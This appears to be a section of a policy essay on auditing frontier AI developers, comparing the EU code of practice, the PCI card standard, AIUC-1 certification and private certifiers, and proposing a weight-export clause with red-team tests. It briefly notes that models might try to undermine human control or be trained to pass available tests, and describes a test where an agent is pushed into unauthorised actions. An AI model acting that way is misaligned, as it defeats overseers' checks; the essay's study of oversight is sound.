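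An assessor's independence depends on more than fees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR. Amodei compared embedded assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors act for a government that can punish the bank.

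METR's later work answers part of this criticism. In October it published a harsh assessment of Anthropic's evidence, although the company could have vetoed it, and in November it questioned whether Anthropic's models were still below a threshold. An assessor that only wanted to please Anthropic probably wouldn't have done either. But these reviews don't show what METR could do if Anthropic ended the arrangement or ignored its advice. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board or another oversight body, and to a government body if nothing else works.

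Suitable assessors are also scarce. Large accounting firms know how to run an audit but have limited experience of frontier AI, while specialist evaluators tend to be small. Homewood and colleagues suggest combining the two, and Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme so that the field can grow without losing quality. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that assessors need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

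More assessors would not help much if none of them could reliably measure the risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that outside groups could do valuable work but worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" as if the science were further along than it is. There are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful models might try to undermine human control, and companies may have trained their models to do well on the available tests. An auditor can confirm that a company ran every test it promised, but for this kind of risk, the auditor may be no better able than the company to say what the results mean for the next model.

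## Requirements that pair named safeguards with outcome tests

Suppose an outsider thinks a developer's system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and then confirms that a named safeguard is in place. If 95 percent of safe systems have this safeguard, but so do 70 percent of unsafe ones, the chance that the system is safe rises only from 50 to 58 percent. An outcome test can be stronger evidence. If 90 percent of safe systems pass it but only 30 percent of unsafe ones do, a pass raises the chance from 50 to 75 percent.

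These percentages are invented. The sum behind them uses a likelihood ratio, which is the share of safe systems that would give a certain result divided by the share of unsafe systems that would. The outsider starts with odds of 1 to 1 and multiplies them by the ratio. If the safeguard check and the test err independently, the outsider can multiply by both ratios:

(0.95/0.70) × (0.90/0.30) ≈ 4.07, and 4.07/(1 + 4.07) ≈ 80 percent

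The errors are independent if having the safeguard doesn't make an unsafe system more likely to pass the test, and the same holds for safe systems. Often the errors aren't independent. For example, an auditor might confirm that two-party authorization protects the main store of model weights, and then test only the main store. Both checks would miss a forgotten backup. Suppose the outsider has only a weaker test with blind spots like this, and that among systems with the safeguard, 90 percent of the safe ones still pass it, but so do 75 percent of the unsafe ones. The test's ratio is then 1.2 instead of 3, and the two results together leave the outsider only 62 percent confident that the system is safe.

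| What the outsider finds | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 50% |
| Safeguard present | 1.36 | 58% |
| Test passed | 3 | 75% |
| Both, with independent errors | 4.07 | 80% |
| Both, with a weaker test that shares blind spots | 1.63 | 62% |
| Safeguard missing | 0.17 | 14% |
| Safeguard present, test failed | 0.19 | 16% |

A missing safeguard is much stronger evidence that a system is unsafe than a present one is that it is safe, because few safe systems lack the safeguard. A cheap checklist is therefore a useful screen before an expensive test. If the errors of the two checks were independent, adding the checklist to the test would reduce the number of unsafe systems that pass from 300 to 210 per 1,000, and the number of safe systems that pass from 900 to 855 per 1,000.

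A drafter who wants both kinds of evidence therefore needs a test that covers what the checklist leaves out. The drafter also has to decide who must prove that the safeguards are good enough and what happens when they fail.

### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European AI Office published in July 2025, combines a required minimum with outside evaluation. Independent experts prepared the code as a voluntary tool to help developers show that they comply with the AI Act, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones.

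Developers can decline to sign the code, but they must then show the European Commission another adequate way of complying with their duties under the Act. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The main requirement is an outcome standard. According to *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, developers must assess whether a model's systemic risks are "acceptable" before they deploy it. If they are not, developers must reduce the risks to an acceptable level before going further. Developers make this judgement themselves, using criteria that they have written and justified.

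The code treats misuse and theft differently. For misuse, it gives examples of measures, such as filtering training data or releasing a model in stages, and the developer chooses what is appropriate. For theft, the developer first sets a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its protections should stop, then implements a list of security measures. If the developer departs from certain listed measures, it must use alternatives that achieve the same objectives.

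Requiring both listed measures and a security goal is more demanding than requiring either alone. To satisfy the security part, a developer must implement every listed measure, even if it feels secure without one, and the measures must also meet the goal. But the developer still sets the goal, and the dispute over which insiders Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covered shows how much can depend on that choice.

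The chapter also has a default for cases that no list covers. Under its opening principles, appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art", unless the developer can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk with something less advanced. This puts the burden of proof on a developer that wants to do less than its best competitors. The default also rises as the industry improves, without any redrafting. But a developer that matches the state of the art can still be unsafe if no company can stop a certain kind of attacker. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice.

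The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions from the code's requirement for independent external evaluations. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't appoint a suitably qualified evaluator.

Both exemptions could leave a model without independent testing. Similarity depends partly on comparable benchmark results, so if the first model's evaluation missed a flaw, the second developer could rely on that mistaken evaluation. And with so few qualified assessors, a developer could honestly report that it had found none. The requirement also concerns evaluations of the model, so an evaluator can fulfil it without trying to steal the weights.

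The code sets no pass mark for these evaluations. If outside testers get dangerous advice from a model, the developer must consider the result when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but the model does not automatically fail. The Commission can challenge the decision, but it would have to argue about what "acceptable" means, which is harder than pointing to a missed threshold.

### Substitutes under the card standard

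Each requirement in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) names a measure, and most also state its objective. Under the "defined approach", a company implements the named measure, and the assessor follows set procedures for examining records, observing staff or systems, and interviewing people. Under the "customized approach", the company may use a different control if it meets the stated objective.

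The council introduced this option in March 2022, in version 4.0 of the standard. The breaches at Heartland, Hannaford and Target happened earlier, so they are not evidence of how well it works.

A company that wants to use a substitute has to go through several steps:

1. It documents the control and explains how it meets the objective.
2. It analyses the risk to show that the control protects at least as well as the named measure would, a duty that Goodspeed (2022), in *PCI DSS v4.0*, sets out.
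3. It tests the control and keeps monitoring whether it works.
4. It gives all of this evidence to the assessor.
5. The assessor devises new tests for the control and runs them.

The company must prove that its alternative protects at least as well as the named measure, which is the default. Nobody knows how much protection is enough under an outcome standard, and this comparison partly solves that problem because the drafters don't have to set a number. However, the default may itself be inadequate, or nobody may have measured what it achieves.

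The customized approach also makes results depend much more on the assessor's skill, because each assessor devises their own test. Under the defined approach, two assessors follow the same procedures and can probably reproduce each other's findings. The standard bars assessors from testing a control they helped design.

The council also limits who can use the option and for what. Some requirements have no customized objective, so a company must meet them as written. For example, certain companies under extra scrutiny must review their user accounts every six months. Companies that assess themselves can't use the customized approach unless they bring in a qualified assessor. According to a post in the council's series on the new version, *PCI DSS v4.0*, the approach is not a workaround for a company that discovers during an assessment that it has missed a requirement.

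A company that can't meet a requirement because of a genuine technical or business constraint has a separate option, called a compensating control. The first post in the council's *PCI DSS v4.0* series explains how one company might use all three options for a single malware requirement. The company could follow the stated rule on most systems, use a compensating control on an old server that can't support the rule, and use a customized control where it has a new way to detect malware.

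Compensating controls must go beyond what the standard already requires. In the standard's own example, a company sends administrators' passwords over the network unencrypted. It can't compensate by requiring complex passwords or locking out people who guess wrongly, because neither stops an eavesdropper from reading a password, and the standard requires both anyway. A company also can't use a compensating control to make up for a task it skipped in the past, such as one due two quarters ago.

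A failed requirement counts as "not in place", even if a fix is scheduled, until the company finishes the fix and the assessor checks again. Incomplete documentation can lead to the same result because, according to *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*, it may leave an assessor unable to validate a control. Card brands and the banks that serve shops run the compliance programmes, so they decide what a company that fails must do next.

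An AI regulator could borrow most of this approach. A developer might replace two-party authorization with hardware that never releases the weights in readable form. If a fixed rule required two-party authorization, the developer would be in breach, even though its weights might be better protected. A customized approach would instead require the developer to show that no one person, including an engineer who maintains the hardware, could take a copy of the weights, and an assessor would design an attack to test that claim.

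### Certification with quarterly retesting

A requirement can also mandate repeated testing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that launched publicly in 2025, runs AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the accountants' institute behind SOC 2 reports has joined with AIUC to offer what they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems. The review combines a SOC 2 examination of a company's general controls with AIUC-1 certification.

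*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the cybersecurity executive Zeltser, describes a certification with more than 50 controls in six areas. An accredited auditor collects evidence and writes a report once a year, while AIUC does the technical testing and repeats it every quarter. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists the requirements, which include third-party tests at least every three months of whether the system produces harmful or out-of-scope outputs.

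*Response to Consultation*, AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board (an international body for financial regulation), illustrates how the certification's controls and tests can fit together. In its hypothetical example, an agent tries to issue an unauthorised refund. The named safeguards are a list of approved tools, limits on transactions, a record of every tool the agent uses and, optionally, human approval of sensitive actions. A tester tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its role. The resulting report records the pass criteria, findings, fixes, retest and remaining risk.

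In this example, the tester attempts exactly what the safeguards should prevent, so a control that is documented but not implemented should fail the test. But if the test and the checklist both cover only the tools that the company has listed, an agent with access to a payment tool the company forgot to list might pass both.

Quarterly tests catch problems sooner than annual ones. If a safeguard breaks at a random moment and the next test is certain to reveal it, the failure goes undetected for an average of about six weeks with quarterly testing and six months with annual testing. Repeated tests can add little confidence, however, if they share the same errors. On the invented figures above, four passes with independent errors would raise the estimated chance that a system is safe from 50 to 99 percent. If all four tests ran the same prompts against the same system, the last three would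 add little to the first.

Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If a safe system passes each independent test 90 percent of the time, it has a 34 percent chance of failing at least one of four. Withdrawing a certificate after any failure would punish many developers of safe systems, but always allowing retests would let developers of unsafe systems keep trying until they passed. Regulators have to treat a borderline score differently from a demonstrated way to bypass a safeguard.

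A system can also change between quarterly tests. AIUC suggested reassessing it, though usually only the affected parts, after a new model version, different permissions, changed instructions or a new threat. This is sensible for a bank's refund agent, but at a frontier developer, changes could come so often that testers never caught up, and the developer would have an incentive to classify most changes as minor.

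Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Someone who sees only the certificate may not learn that the system has since failed a test. The vendor also chooses which auditor to hire and, because the certification doesn't define "AI agent", what to certify.

His main worry is that AIUC writes the framework, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He compares this to credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would directly hurt their insurance business.

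The strength of that incentive depends on who pays the claims. AIUC would lose much less from a bad certificate if it earned a commission while another insurer covered the losses. Insurance policies also normally cap payouts, so even an insurer that pays every claim has no direct financial reason to care whether a disaster costs twice its limit or a thousand times as much. In the catastrophes that concern AI regulators, most of the harm could be above any such limit.

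Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that AIUC's first investors included Ben Mann, a founder of Anthropic. A regulator would have to consider this investment before letting AIUC certify Anthropic, though it doesn't show that AIUC is lenient.

So far the certification has mostly covered business products. KPMG, an accounting firm that has had its own system certified, names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other holders. A certificate for one of their agents doesn't show whether the company that trained the underlying model keeps its weights secure. The SOC 2 examination may not cover the weights either. Desai (2026), whose firm sells these assessments, calls the paired offering promising in *Schellman CEO*, but argues that better methods don't guarantee credible results if the assessors lack independence or expertise.

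| Design | Who must prove what | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | The developer shows that risks are acceptable and that any alternative security measure achieves the same objective | The developer must reduce the risk before going further, and the Commission can impose fines under the AI Act |
| Card standard's customized approach | The company shows that its substitute protects at least as well as the named measure, and the assessor tests it | The requirement counts as not in place until the company fixes the control and the assessor checks it again |
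| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | The vendor gives the auditor evidence of its controls, and AIUC tests the agent | The certificate may not reflect a failed quarterly retest, so buyers have to ask for the results |

### Competing private certifiers

AIUC's customers decide for themselves how much weight to give its certificate, but a government could give such certificates legal force. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise and oversee several private bodies, which would certify that developers meet a heightened standard of care. Developers who opted in would, in return, be protected from tort liability (lawsuits for damages) when customers misuse their models.

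Ball argues that traditional regulators and standard-setting bodies are unlikely to adapt fast enough. Nobody yet knows the best way to oversee frontier AI, so he wants different bodies to try different technical standards and ways of verifying compliance, and to compete on cost. Because the scheme is voluntary, developers would also have to prefer certification to going without it. A private body could help developers share safety information that competition law might prevent them from exchanging directly.

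Ball would certify companies instead of individual models. Developers already update their models almost weekly, and definitions based on how a model was trained can quickly go out of date. He notes that many such definitions missed the first reasoning models, even though they were plainly at the frontier. A certifier that looked at the whole company could examine its internal use of models as well as its products, which would have been relevant to the Hugging Face incident.

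The usual objection is that certifiers will compete on leniency. Suppose a strict certifier passes 90 percent of safe developers and 30 percent of unsafe ones, while a lenient one passes 90 and 80 percent. An outsider who is initially 50 percent confident that a developer is safe should become 75 percent confident if it has the strict certificate, but only 53 percent confident if it has the lenient one. Both certificates would give the developer the same protection from lawsuits. A developer that doubts its own safeguards therefore has an incentive to choose the lenient certifier, so that certifier's clients will probably be less safe than average, making its certificate even weaker evidence of safety than calculated here.

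Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, and government oversight could help. An official body could retest a sample of certified developers and compare how often each certifier had missed a serious flaw. But there are only a handful of frontier developers. If six of them were split evenly among three certifiers, each certifier would have two clients, far too few to estimate its error rate. Losing one client might also cost a certifier half its income from this work. This could soon be a practical problem, because California has created a legal framework for independent verification organisations.

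Another difficulty is that Ball's proposal would protect certified developers from some lawsuits. Lawsuits work partly like an outcome standard, because a developer may have to pay when its safeguards fail, whatever measures it had in place. If certification depended mainly on named measures, a developer could escape liability for a bad outcome because it had completed a checklist. Offering liability protection in return for certification looks much better if certification depends on demanding tests and developers lose the protection when they fail one.

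### A sample clause for two-party authorization

The designs above can be combined in a single requirement. The clause below is an illustration:

1. No one may export model weights unless a second authorised person has approved the export. This applies to every copy, including backups and copies that partner companies hold.
2. The developer may use a different control if it first shows an independent auditor that the control stops one person from exporting weights at least as reliably.
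3. Each year, the auditor submits 60 unauthorised export requests, without warning and on different dates. The auditor chooses the systems and the types of request, and uses dummy files.
4. If any request succeeds, the developer suspends exports from the affected systems until it has fixed the cause and blocked a new set of 60 requests. Compliance with paragraph 1 or 2 does not excuse a failed test.
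5. The developer publishes the number and types of requests, all the results, including those of failed rounds, and the systems that the auditor did not test.

If the developer blocks all 60 requests, the 3/n rule gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 5 percent on the failure rate for requests of that kind. A control that lets through one unauthorised request in 100 would still have a 55 percent chance of blocking all 60. The auditor would need about 300 requests, all blocked, to bring the bound down to 1 percent.

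The auditor also has to decide what to vary. If all 60 requests lack a second approval and go to the same server, the software will probably handle them all the same way, and testing 60 will reveal little more than testing one. A better set might include 20 requests with no second approval, 20 in which one person controls both approving accounts, and 20 with an unfamiliar destination that a careful colleague should refuse. The bound for each type is then about 14 percent, because each type is tested with only 20 requests.

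The last type tests staff, who may behave differently once they know a test is under way. After catching the first suspicious request, they may read the next few more carefully than usual. Spreading the requests over a year and mixing them with ordinary work both reduce this effect.

Even a perfect score leaves collusion and the takeover of two unrelated accounts untested. Someone with administrator rights might also copy the files directly, without submitting a request. The auditor can test only the copies it knows about, so paragraph 3 would miss a forgotten backup just as paragraph 1 did. To make this less likely, the auditor would need to search for copies independently of the developer's inventory. A penetration test that starts from an ordinary employee's account could cover some of the other ways to get the files.

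A failed test should also change the requirement. If an auditor got an export approved by taking over a dormant account, the next version of the clause could require developers to close such accounts. The list of safeguards would then grow in response to demonstrated failures, though it would still offer little guidance on attacks that nobody had tried. Pistillo proposes a similar loop, in which developers choose measures based on the content of their safety cases and the confidence those cases support, and keep updating their safety policies to match.

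### Cost, equivalence and excuses

The most obvious objection to these combined requirements is that developers must pay both to install the named measure and to test the result. Substituting a different measure costs even more. The PCI Security Standards Council warns that customized controls take more documentation and more effort to validate, and recommends them only for companies with mature risk management, which a frontier developer with 30 employees might not have.

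On the figures at the start of this section, the checklist raises the outsider's confidence only from 75 to 80 percent once the system has passed a good test. Whether that gain justifies the checklist depends on the time and money it takes. Confirming that a second-approver rule exists might take an auditor an hour, while a serious attack on the weights could occupy a team for months, so it makes sense to check the rule first and cancel the attack if the rule is missing. Requiring a costly measure makes much less sense if most unsafe developers would install it anyway.

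Disputes over equivalence are harder to avoid. In the hardware example, the developer could say that its system is safer because no employee can export the weights, even with a colleague's help. A critic could answer that the developer now depends on the hardware's maker, and that one engineer with the right signing key might defeat the protection. Both may be right, because the two controls fail in different ways. Nobody has measured how often two-party authorization prevents theft, so judging whether the hardware does so "at least as reliably" means comparing two unknown quantities.

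Under the card standard, the company and its assessor should agree that a substitute fully meets the objective. But the company often pays the assessor, and outsiders may never see their reasoning. A regulator could publish its decisions on substitutes so that later developers and critics could use them as precedents. It could also disallow substitutes for some requirements. An inventory of every copy of the weights would be a good requirement to protect this way, because most other checks depend on it.

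Finally, a developer that fails a test may argue that it completed the checklist and that the testers used an unrealistic method. The complaint about the method will sometimes be justified, and the developer should be able to make it. But the completed checklist is only weak evidence that the system is safe. On the invented figures, the chance that the system is safe is 12.5 percent after a failed test, and it rises only to about 16 percent if the named safeguard is also found in place.

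Developers could also cite a passed test to excuse a missing safeguard. If errors are independent, a system that passes the test but lacks the safeguard has a 33 percent chance of being safe. This estimate is based on treating the missing safeguard as a sign of neglect. The estimate should be higher if the developer deliberately installed something better, which is a good reason to require developers to prove before the test that a substitute is equivalent to the named safeguard.
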